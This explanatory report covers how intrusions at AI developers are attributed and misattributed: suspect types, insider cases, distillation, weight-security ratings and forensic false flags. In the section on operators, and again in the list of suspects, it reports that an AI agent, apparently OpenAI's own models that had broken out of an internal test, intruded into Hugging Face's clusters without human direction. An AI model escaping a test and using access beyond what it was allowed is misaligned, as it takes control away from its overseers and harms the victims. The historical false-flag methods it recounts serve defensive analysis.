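# Misattribution and false flags in intrusions at AI developers

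## What it means to attribute an intrusion at an AI developer

In computer security, attribution means judging which machine, person, organisation or state is responsible for an intrusion. An intrusion is any unauthorised access to a computer system, whether by a thief copying files, a spy reading mail or a bored teenager looking around. Misattribution means blaming the wrong party, through either deception or honest error.

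Suppose an AI developer (a company or institute that trains AI models or hosts the models, data and tools used to build them) finds an intruder in its training systems. Someone logged in with an engineer's password while the engineer was asleep, and has been reading files for weeks. The developer wants the intruder out, and its government wants to know whether a rival state sent them. Closing the hole and changing the passwords may take days, but answering the government's question can take months, and a wrong answer could set two states against each other over something neither planned.

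### What the stranger can reach

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has, in effect, the model without paying to train it. An intruder may also copy or corrupt the training data, read the training code, or use the clusters of linked processors on which models are trained. Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) are worth stealing because they give access to all the rest.

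Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion at a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed datasets. The intruder then harvested cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and no evidence of tampering with its public models. It also reported removing the intruder's foothold, which is access an intruder keeps in order to return or act later.

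An administrator's credential that lets an intruder copy a model's weights will often also let them overwrite the weights, so the developer cannot tell from the access alone whether the intruder came to steal or to sabotage.

### Machine, operator, organisation, state

Attributing an intrusion can mean identifying any of three things, which Lin distinguishes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016): the machine it came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately to blame. When a government suspects a rival, it also needs to divide the party to blame into the organisation that the person works for and the state, if any, behind that organisation.

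Lin's invented case shows that the computer used in an intrusion, the person controlling it and whoever is ultimately responsible can be far apart. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the intrusion. George, who is in Greece, has hijacked her computer. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey that some activity at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble, but neither man mentioned hacking.

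Finding the machine relies mostly on technical forensics. Records on the San Francisco computer show the internet address of Karen's computer. Her internet provider can match the address to a subscriber if it still has the records. On her computer, investigators may find malicious software that keeps contacting an address in Greece. Investigators cannot always follow the trail to its end. Each hop also raises a legal question, because the investigators do not own Karen's computer, and if she lived in Brazil, they might need Brazil's permission to examine it.

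Even if investigators reach the Greek machine, anyone could have been sitting at it or could have stolen George's login, so the evidence for who the operator was has to come partly from elsewhere. In Lin's case, US intelligence has secretly infiltrated a private Chinese forum, where George asked about security at the San Francisco facility eight days before the attack. Typing rhythm can also distinguish one person from all others, but investigators can name that person only if they already have a sample of that person's typing to compare.

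The operator need not be a person. The abstract of the journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often" a human being. The intruder at Hugging Face was instead an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that the intrusion came from OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of an internal test without an employee directing them.

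Investigators link a person to an organisation by looking for ties of employment, money or command. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike did this. He started with an online handle that recurred across several intrusions and used registration data to connect it to a real man, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Buildings, equipment and military hats in the pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Because the organisation was part of an army, identifying it also identified the state.

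Identifying a crime group as the intruder does not settle whether a state was involved, because the group may be a proxy, meaning a group outside government that acts for a state or with its support or tolerance. Lin sets out a scale of state involvement, adapted from the cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey. At the lowest level, a state prohibits hacking but cannot enforce the ban. At higher levels it tolerates the hackers, then encourages them, then directs them, and at the highest level its own military or intelligence services do the hacking. The definition of a proxy covers both a gang that its government only tolerates and one that takes weekly orders from it, though a victim's government would presumably want to respond to them differently.

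Forensic evidence cannot settle how much involvement makes a state responsible for an intrusion. By convention, a state is held responsible for a missile fired by its warship unless it can show that the captain acted without authority. Hackers don't display a nationality as warships do, and states have agreed on no equivalent rule for them. In George's case, Lin finds a plausible argument for blaming each of Greece, China, the crime group and Russia, and leaves the choice to political judgement. The choice also matters legally, because international law engages a state's responsibility only if the unlawful act is attributable to that state, as Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*.

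Investigators who identify the machine used in an intrusion still have to establish who operated it and who, if anyone, ordered the intrusion. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as the analysis moves from technical questions to political ones, because each step relies less on traces of the intrusion and more on assumption. Investigators do not always work in that order, though. A spy in a minister's office, for example, might report that the minister ordered an intrusion that the victim has not yet noticed.

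### Wrong party, wrong sponsor, wrong purpose

Misattribution in the strict sense means naming the wrong party. In Lin's example, a spreadsheet vanishes from an office computer, and network records correctly show that a supervisor's machine deleted it. But an outsider may have tricked the supervisor or used her account, in which case an investigator who relies only on the records will accuse the wrong person.

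Investigators can also identify the right people but the wrong sponsor. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical based on the 2012 attack that disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In it, Saudi investigators correctly trace the attack to a few activists from Saudi Arabia's Shia minority. Investigators prejudiced against that minority might assume that Iran gave the orders, even if the evidence did not support the link. Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that criminal groups sometimes consist of state hackers moonlighting for money. An investigator could correctly identify such a hacker and his government employer and still be wrong to conclude that the government ordered the intrusion.

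Investigators may also name the right state but misread its purpose. A state that breaks into an AI developer may want to copy the weights, or it may be preparing to sabotage an AI project by damaging, corrupting or stopping it. Its purpose can be unclear even when the intrusion causes visible damage. Rid and Buchanan observe that an intrusion that causes a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. A crashed training run could be interpreted in the same ways. Scholars call the underlying problem the cybersecurity dilemma, in which access gained for spying or defence looks to the target like preparation for attack. The problem would be worse under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

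These errors need different remedies. More forensic work has a fair chance of clearing the supervisor, but it would help much less in establishing what a foreign ministry wanted because, as Rid and Buchanan remark, the code used to break in rarely reveals a motive.

Deception can cause any of these errors. A false flag is evidence planted so that investigators blame someone else. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, the malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted such evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, an outlet that covers intelligence and security, whoever plants the evidence may only want to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. This can work even if experts aren't fooled, because voters and allied parliaments, unlike intelligence services, mostly cannot look beyond the forensic traces.

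Investigators can blame the wrong party even when nobody has planted false evidence. The Cipher Brief gives the example of an intrusion that happened during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. These traces prove little, because any hacker in Russia might leave them, with or without the government's support, and so might an impostor. If the hacker is an ordinary criminal and investigators blame the Kremlin, the error is their own and not the result of deception. Bias makes such errors easier. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) lists subjectivity among the drawbacks of relying on expert analysts, and Rid and Buchanan add that organisations can amplify bias as reports move up to people who expect a particular answer.

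### Who attributes, and by what standard

The victim of an intrusion can see its own machines in more detail than anyone else, but it can't see much beyond them. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct a timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. Its disclosure did not name a culprit, and at that point the company did not know which AI model had driven the agent. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. A victim doesn't have to meet any formal standard of proof, and it hardly needs one for its immediate purposes. If its files are disappearing, it has good reason to block the computer the attack is coming from, whether or not that computer's owner is innocent.

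Security firms see many victims, so they can compare indicators, which are traces such as an address, a file, a stolen credential or an account that may appear in more than one case. They set their own standards for attribution. Google uses the label "UNC", for uncategorized, for clusters of activity in the early stages of investigation, when it is not yet ready to name anyone. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the US intelligence confidence scale with small changes. Lin values such firms chiefly because they publish evidence that outsiders can examine. He also notes that a striking report is good advertising, that firms have reason to publish before their competitors do, and that their findings do not go through interagency review before release.

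Intelligence services can draw on more kinds of sources, which Rid and Buchanan call having a wider aperture. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into US government departments, contractors and universities that came to light in 1998. Investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. Using all of this evidence, they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

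These services report in levels of confidence. In US usage, high confidence generally means that the judgement rests on high-quality information or that the question allows a solid answer. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or the sources doubtful. Lin stresses that these levels are not courtroom standards. A government deciding a matter of national security asks whether acting is reasonable given everything it knows. There is no impartial judge, and the accused has no right of reply.

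Governments can draw on a wider range of sources than private firms, but they often keep their evidence secret. In 2016 several private firms publicly blamed Russian intelligence for the hack of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. That October, two US government bodies announced that the intelligence community was also confident that Russia was responsible. Their statement offered no evidence, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*.

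Prosecutors work under stricter rules. They can compel internet providers to hand over records, but they must be able to show how they obtained their evidence. In *Attribution by Indictment*, Keitner counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them from 2018. Yet an indictment requires only probable cause. If the accused foreign officer stays at home, prosecutors never have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, as they would for a conviction.

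A minister who hears that "everyone" blames the same state should ask which firms and agencies that includes. A firm and an agency may both report high confidence but rely on quite different evidence. Their judgements may also be less independent than they seem because, as Lin notes, officials sometimes suggest to contacts in private firms where to look.

### The order of the work

An investigation starts with a list of suspects, because a trace helps only if it fits one of them better than the others. Investigators then examine the traces, set aside those an intruder could have forged, and compare the rest with each suspect. They must be able to defend their conclusion to people who dispute it, including the accused state and allies who have not seen the secret evidence. The next questions are what the intruder intended and how to respond.

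Rid and Buchanan reject any fixed checklist for attribution because, in real cases, new details prompt new hypotheses and send analysts back to evidence they thought they had finished with. The response also sometimes begins before attribution is complete. Lin argues that the more severe a government's planned response, the more confidence it should need, so a diplomatic protest requires less than a destructive strike. But public pressure to act tends to come early, when investigators have the least evidence.

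## Listing who could be behind the intrusion

It is safer to begin by listing everyone who might have broken into an AI developer, including the mundane candidates. An official who asks only whether a rival state did it will probably find reasons to think so. States that are building AI have an obvious motive and plenty of skilled hackers, and with some effort an analyst can make almost any trace fit them.

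The table lists six types of human suspect. They overlap, since an engineer may steal for a competitor and a gang may work for a ministry. Any of them may have an AI agent carry out the intrusion, and an agent may also act without human direction, as happened at Hugging Face.

| Suspect | Usual motive | Usual way in | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money, from ransom or from selling data and access | Stolen passwords, fake login pages, tampered software | Ransom demands, data for sale, the same tools at many unrelated victims |
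| Insiders | Money, a better job, a grudge, pressure from outside | The access their job already gives them | Valid logins, odd downloads, copies in personal accounts |
| Hacktivists | Publicity for a cause | Poorly secured machines that face the internet | Defaced pages, leaked files, a public claim of responsibility |
| Proxies | The sponsor's aims, often mixed with their own | The same as for criminals or hacktivists | Ordinary criminal or activist tools, used on targets that interest the sponsor |
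| Intelligence services | Secrets, or access for later use | Tailored emails, unknown software flaws, recruited staff | Long, quiet access and no attempt to make money |
| Commercial rivals | A short cut to a competing product | Poached or bribed staff, hired hackers | Interest in designs and code, then a suspiciously similar product |

Most of these traces fit more than one row. Months of quiet access suggest a spy, but a criminal waiting for a buyer leaves the same trace, as does an employee thinking of changing jobs.

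### Criminals and lone hackers

In early 2023, someone broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), which draws on the New York Times, OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public. It reasoned that the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. Some employees were uneasy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager there, argued that a state such as China could just as easily have got in.

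OpenAI and Aschenbrenner could both be right, because OpenAI was judging who broke in and Aschenbrenner was worried about who could have. If a lone hacker can read the forum, a foreign intelligence service presumably can too, but that is no reason to think one did. OpenAI is better placed to know because it held the records, though outsiders have only seen its conclusion.

The stolen material makes the case look more like espionage than it may have been. Discussions of product designs are hard to sell on a criminal market, and a foreign intelligence service would want them. But the forum may simply have been the first system the hacker managed to open.

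Some intruders want neither money nor secrets. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI using a competitor's AI model. If they had kept quiet, OpenAI's investigators might have faced an intrusion by capable people abroad who showed no interest in profit, a description that also roughly fits spies.

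Organised criminals often reach a company through a supply-chain compromise, in which they tamper with a software package or break into a supplier, then collect credentials from every customer that uses it. AI developers use a lot of outside code and data, so one of them may be among hundreds of victims. Investigators who look only at the developer will see that an intruder has credentials for a training cluster and will naturally assume that the cluster was the target. If they ask the supplier's other customers, they may learn that dentists and furniture shops lost passwords in the same week, and that nobody had singled out the developer. The thieves may also sell the credentials, in which case the person who stole them and the person who used them have different motives.

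Anthropic's 2026 threat report, which covers misuse of its own models, includes breaches by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and extorting its owners. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the same report describes Chinese undergraduates who ran what amounted to a workshop for exploits, code that uses software flaws to break into systems. Neither operation was an intrusion at an AI developer, but an investigator who correctly traced one of the students' exploits to China could still wrongly blame the Chinese government.

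### Insiders

An employee with a valid login does not have to break in, so an insider can leave very little digital evidence, and the best evidence against them may come from other sources.

In late September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the FBI's subsequent case against one of the company's engineers. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed him near the room, which he had no authority to use, about half a dozen times that month. He had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. The company put a camera in the room, and it filmed him going in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder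 unattended in another room.

The FBI's account, if right, establishes that the engineer planted the device but not whom he did it for. The authorities gave no purpose for the recordings in their complaint, and OpenAI reported no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Leading AI developers employ people from many countries, and the engineer's Saudi nationality does not show whether he was working for a government, a competitor or himself, though some people will be tempted to treat it as evidence.

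Insiders can also cause damage that looks like the work of a state. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting its model training, the kind of project that a rival state might want to slow down. If the company had not found a culprit, officials in Beijing who learned that training runs at a leading Chinese developer kept failing might well have suspected the United States before they suspected an intern.

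Insiders can include contractors as well as employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which supply human judgements for training, exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used it for work outside their assignments. This access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in the same month, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. The two accounts may describe the same incident. An analyst who knew only that strangers had been using an unreleased frontier model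 for weeks would probably have thought of a foreign government.

A state can turn an employee into its agent or get its own agent hired. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it has received job applications from people using false identities and expects more. The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. An engineer who copies files under threat from a foreign service leaves the same access logs as one who copies them to impress a new employer. To tell them apart, investigators need bank records, messages or a confession.

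### Hacktivists and proxies

Hacktivists break into systems or disrupt them for a political cause. Those who target an AI developer might object to its military contracts or to AI itself, or might support the other side in a war. Examples from industry and public utilities show how hard such groups can be to classify.

*From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson et al., 2025) reports that most hacktivists in the 2000s and early 2010s mocked governments and corporations, but many now side openly with a government. Since 2022, some have moved from flooding websites with traffic to attacking the equipment that runs factories and utilities. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, purportedly pro-Israel, damaged three Iranian steel manufacturers and claimed to have warned the emergency services beforehand. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group reportedly linked to Iran's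 Revolutionary Guard, attacked Israeli-made industrial controllers and displayed anti-Israel messages on their screens. The attack left 180 customers of one facility without water for two days.

Derbyshire and colleagues rate a group on two scales, the impact of its attacks and its alignment with the aims of its home state. They record the state's actual involvement separately, if it is known, and a group can share its government's aims without having any contact with officials. If a patriotic group wiped an AI developer's training cluster and boasted about it, it would score high on both scales, but investigators would still have no evidence that its government had asked for the attack or known about it.

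One reason to suspect a state anyway is that learning to attack industrial equipment is expensive, as Derbyshire and colleagues point out, and a group of volunteers may struggle to do it without outside support. At an AI developer, this reasoning seems to apply best to a data centre's cooling and power systems. It applies less well to the training software, much of which is widely used and familiar to thousands of engineers from their jobs.

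A public claim of responsibility is limited evidence of who was behind an intrusion. Many hacktivist claims are exaggerated or unverified, and a group may take credit for an accident or for somebody else's work. A state can also invent an activist group to hide the role of its own hackers. The most useful evidence that a group is a state's proxy lies outside the victim's network, in payments, orders and shared staff. Until investigators have some of this evidence, they should list the suspect as "a group that favours state X" rather than just "state X".

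### Intelligence services

Intelligence services have good reasons to want what AI developers hold. Anthropic attributed one 2025 campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies. Developers are hiring as though they expect spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Constantin, who relays reporting by the Financial Times, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. These recruits should be better than most people at recognising the work of a foreign service, but they may also be quicker to suspect one.

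In October 2026, the security firm Proofpoint published a case in which hackers used an AI developer's name but did not touch its systems. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, describes how the group, which Proofpoint calls TA419, impersonated real people. In February it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July it posed as a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist, and invited experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist. In later messages, the group sent malicious files or tried to get the recipients' passwords.

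Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US allegations of hacking. The choice of targets is decent evidence here, because few people would go to such trouble to read the mail of export-control specialists. It would be much weaker evidence at an AI developer, because almost everyone in the table would want the weights of a leading model. An intruder's interest in them does little to distinguish a Chinese spy from a Russian one, or from a thief.

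The hackers in the TA419 campaign approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. Although the hackers were suspected of working for a rival state and Anthropic's name was on the emails, the evidence did not point to preparations for sabotage. A hurried summary that mentioned only Chinese hackers, Anthropic and military use of Claude would have made the campaign sound far more alarming.

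### Commercial rivals

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, shows how a theft committed for business can lead to an accusation against a state, and how far that accusation can proceed before it fails.

From May 2022 to April 2023 Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology to his personal cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that during this time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and that he later founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

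When the US Department of Justice announced charges in 2024, a US attorney said Ding had been secretly working to enrich himself and two companies based in China. The case had grown by the time of the trial, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts meant that he had stolen "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China", in the words of the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury took only three hours to reach its unanimous verdict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

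In August the judge threw out the espionage counts against Ding but left the theft counts in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (*Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

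Prosecutors had some basis for linking the theft to the Chinese state. Ding's presentations to investors stressed China's national policy of promoting AI, and he had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government with a plan to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. One would expect this both of someone stealing for China and of a founder seeking money in a country where officials hand out a lot of it, and the jury and the judge evidently weighed it differently. The acquittal does not establish that no official knew of the theft, but a minister who had cited the verdict in February as proof that Beijing was stealing from Google would have had to retract that claim in August.

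The US State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities, including Ding's company and a start-up investor with several of its funds. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or profit from a significant theft of US trade secrets, which a private company can do without government help. Ding is appealing his remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

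A rival company can sometimes get what it wants without an intrusion, by sending a model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, have accused six AI firms based in China of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. People often call distillation an attack, and it may well break the developer's terms of use. But someone who does it through ordinary accounts has not entered any system without authorisation, has not accessed the weights and has no foothold from which to damage anything.

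Distillation should therefore be counted separately from intrusion. An official who hears of thousands of "Chinese attacks on US AI companies" may picture intruders inside the training clusters, when most of the incidents could be customers querying a model. The distinction is less clear if the copier uses stolen credentials, because that is unauthorised access even if the copier gets only text. A company that can use distillation to learn much of what it wants from a rival's public product also has less reason to risk a break-in, though it would still get more from the weights themselves.

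### How weak protection lengthens the list

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute, that rates how well a developer can protect its model weights from digital or physical theft. Both companies are at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates and other groups without state backing, but cannot reliably stop the skilled government hackers that levels 4 and 5 are meant to guard against.

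Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. She wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive material. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the companies' work on their models.

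Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, although outsiders can miss holes as easily as defences. The objection barely weakens the conclusion, because Anthropic had conceded the main point itself. According to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report that August placed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The gap is also partly deliberate. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers' safety commitments, points out that Anthropic wrote its security standard to protect weights against "most attackers", and that Google DeepMind recommends level 4 only for models that have taken over nearly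 all AI research from humans.

An official under pressure could easily misread a level 3 rating as proof that a government was behind an intrusion. They might reason that the defences stop criminals and fail against governments, so whoever got in must have been a government. This mistake would lead straight to an accusation against a rival state.

The rating does not support that conclusion. It concerns the security of model weights, while the cases above involved a staff forum, a meeting room and a contractor's key. It describes the kinds of attacker that a developer can generally keep out, so such an attacker could still occasionally succeed, and the reviews did not clearly find that either company had reached even that level. The three researchers from Hacktron got into OpenAI without state backing.

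Weak protection also adds governments to the list. If a developer had reached level 5, only a few intelligence services might get in, and a successful intrusion would be evidence that one of them was responsible. At level 3, a middling service with a few good hackers may succeed, and so may a contractor that works for several governments. So even an investigator with good grounds to suspect a state cannot assume it was the most powerful rival. Allies spy too, and an ally curious about a leading model would have a strong reason to make its intrusion look like someone else's.

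### What past cases can and cannot tell an investigator

Investigators would benefit from knowing each class's base rate, the share of intrusions it is responsible for. If criminals carried out nine in ten intrusions at AI developers, an investigator would want strong evidence before blaming a state for the next one. Nobody can work out the base rates for AI developers from public information.

Part of the trouble is that the known cases came to light haphazardly. Anthropic heard about its contractors from a tip, and OpenAI's 2023 breach became public through a newspaper more than a year later. Intruders who hide well will be missing from any tally, and intelligence services presumably hide better than most.

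An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that AI developers suffer 100 intrusions in a year, 20 by intelligence services and 80 by everyone else. The developers notice 5 of the 20 and 48 of the 80. They then publish 4 of the 5, because foreign spying is newsworthy, and 8 of the 48. Intelligence services are responsible for 20 per cent of all the intrusions, about 9 per cent of those the developers notice and a third of those they publish. With other numbers, the intelligence services' share of published intrusions could just as easily be too low.

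An investigator working on a case needs the middle figure, the share among intrusions that somebody noticed, because the intrusion under investigation was noticed too. Undetected spies are a serious worry for defenders, but they should not raise the odds that a state was behind this intrusion. Unfortunately, the middle figure is in the private files of a few companies, each of which has seen only its own cases.

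Attribution also affects disclosure. OpenAI kept quiet about an intrusion in 2023 partly because it had decided that the hacker was a private individual. If other developers follow the same rule, the public record will leave out intrusions attributed to lone hackers, and its readers will come to believe that states do most of the hacking.

Companies also have their own reasons to name a state. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 espionage campaign was good publicity because it implied that Chinese hackers preferred an American model to a Chinese one. A theft by a powerful state is also less embarrassing for a company than a theft by an intern. These motives don't make the attribution false, and a company may have equally selfish reasons to say nothing. Naming a state invites questions from customers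 and regulators about how the spies got in, and the company might later have to defend the claim with evidence it would rather not publish.

If developers had to report incidents, a regulator could count the cases that companies now keep to themselves, including the ones they blamed on nobody in particular, though not the intruders whom no developer has noticed. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three schemes for holding AI developers to common security standards, one run by a new government regulator, one tied to federal contracts and one run by the industry. All three would require developers to report incidents. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect security practices to stay uneven if companies regulate themselves.

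## Reading the technical traces and judging which could be forged

A trace that fits only one suspect is still weak evidence if someone else could easily have planted it. Security researchers had long warned about false flags but had published few examples. In *Wave Your False Flags!*, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) gave some from their work at the security firm Kaspersky Lab and argued that even moderately skilled intruders were already planting evidence.

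### Addresses and servers

Intruders need servers to send commands to their malware and to receive stolen files. Because servers take money and effort to set up, groups tend to reuse them, so an address that turns up in two intrusions suggests that the same group carried out both. How the intruder got the server also matters, as Rid and Buchanan explain. A company that rents out servers may have registration records and logs, and a server the intruder owns may reveal the intruder's location, but a hijacked machine mostly leads to another victim.

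Attackers can easily disguise their IP addresses. Cloud Atlas, a group that spied mainly on Russian government and diplomatic targets, seemed to work from South Korea until researchers found that most of its addresses belonged to hijacked home routers.

Intruders are more likely to make a mistake when they connect to their own servers to collect files or check that everything still works. They nearly always hide these connections with an anonymising service such as Tor, but sometimes they forget. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once failed to turn on Tor before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had compromised, which revealed his real IP address.

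Shared addresses can mislead even if nobody has forged anything. In 2015 a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army hacked the Saudi foreign ministry, and many researchers thought Iran was behind it. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suggested that Sofacy, a group many researchers link to Russian intelligence, might be responsible instead. Part of their evidence was that both groups used the email provider Yandex and the same block of internet addresses. They acknowledged that this was not solid proof. Millions of people use Yandex, so several such matches may be weaker evidence than they seem.

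### Code and the marks left in it

Programmers often reuse code that works, so two pieces of malware that share unusual code may have the same author. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, shared key modules with Duqu, a spying tool discovered in 2011. That code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both.

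This inference is much stronger if the second author must have had the source code. Anyone who captures a compiled program can run it again, but building something new from it is much harder.

In November 2012, Turla, a group that most researchers believe to be Russian, used someone else's compiled program to mislead investigators as it withdrew. A European victim had called in its incident-response team but left the infected machine running, and Turla noticed. It installed Quarian, a rare piece of Chinese malware that contacted servers in Beijing, and then removed its own tools. The investigators spent many hours pursuing the Chinese lead, but Quarian had played no part in the spying, and Turla did not control the servers in Beijing. If the investigators had been able to establish when Quarian was installed, they might have noticed that this happened after their investigation began.

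Planted evidence often has no practical use, which can give it away. In 2015 an intruder whom Kaspersky named TigerMilk attacked Peruvian institutions with malware that carried a stolen digital certificate, used to verify where a program comes from. The makers of Stuxnet had used the same certificate, but it had expired in 2010 and could no longer help malware past security checks. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no reason to use it except to cast suspicion on Stuxnet's makers. They could not explain how TigerMilk, whose malware was otherwise clumsy, got it. The makers of Olympic Destroyer made a related mistake when they forged a file header that did not match the rest of the program.

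A later version of Duqu, which infected Kaspersky, contained the phrase "ugly.gorilla", the online name of Wang Dong, one of five Chinese army officers whom the United States had indicted in 2014. Someone who only searched the web for the phrase might have blamed the Chinese army. Kaspersky's researchers thought that attribution absurd, partly because Wang's group would have needed the original Duqu's source code to write the later version.

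Compiled programs can also retain details of the programmer's computer, such as its language settings, its clock and the names of its folders. In 2014 Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto, whose servers were scattered from Malaysia to the Czech Republic. But its programmers had used computers with Spanish settings, and their code contained slang that the researchers thought few foreigners would know. Rid and Buchanan consider such marks worth studying but relatively easy to fake. Slang is presumably harder to fake than a setting, because the forger has to know the language well.

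Some forgers plant too many false clues. The Cloud Atlas malware had Arabic text in its BlackBerry version, along with "God_Save_The_Queen", and Hindi in its Android version. No single nationality explains this mix, although the programmers may have borrowed code from several places. The group also sent its victims a document that it had probably stolen from an adviser at the Spanish embassy in Moscow. The document carried genuine traces of a Spanish speaker's computer, but these revealed nothing about the hackers.

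### Working hours and methods

People with jobs usually keep regular hours, so investigators plot the times at which an intruder is active. According to the 2014 US indictment, the Chinese officers' servers checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and the officers switched them off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. But Singapore, Manila and Perth share Shanghai's time zone, so this pattern is better evidence for an existing suspicion than grounds for a new one. An intruder could easily keep false hours for a week, but over several months they would probably slip by fixing a failed server at the wrong time of night or taking a holiday that the supposed culprits do not celebrate.

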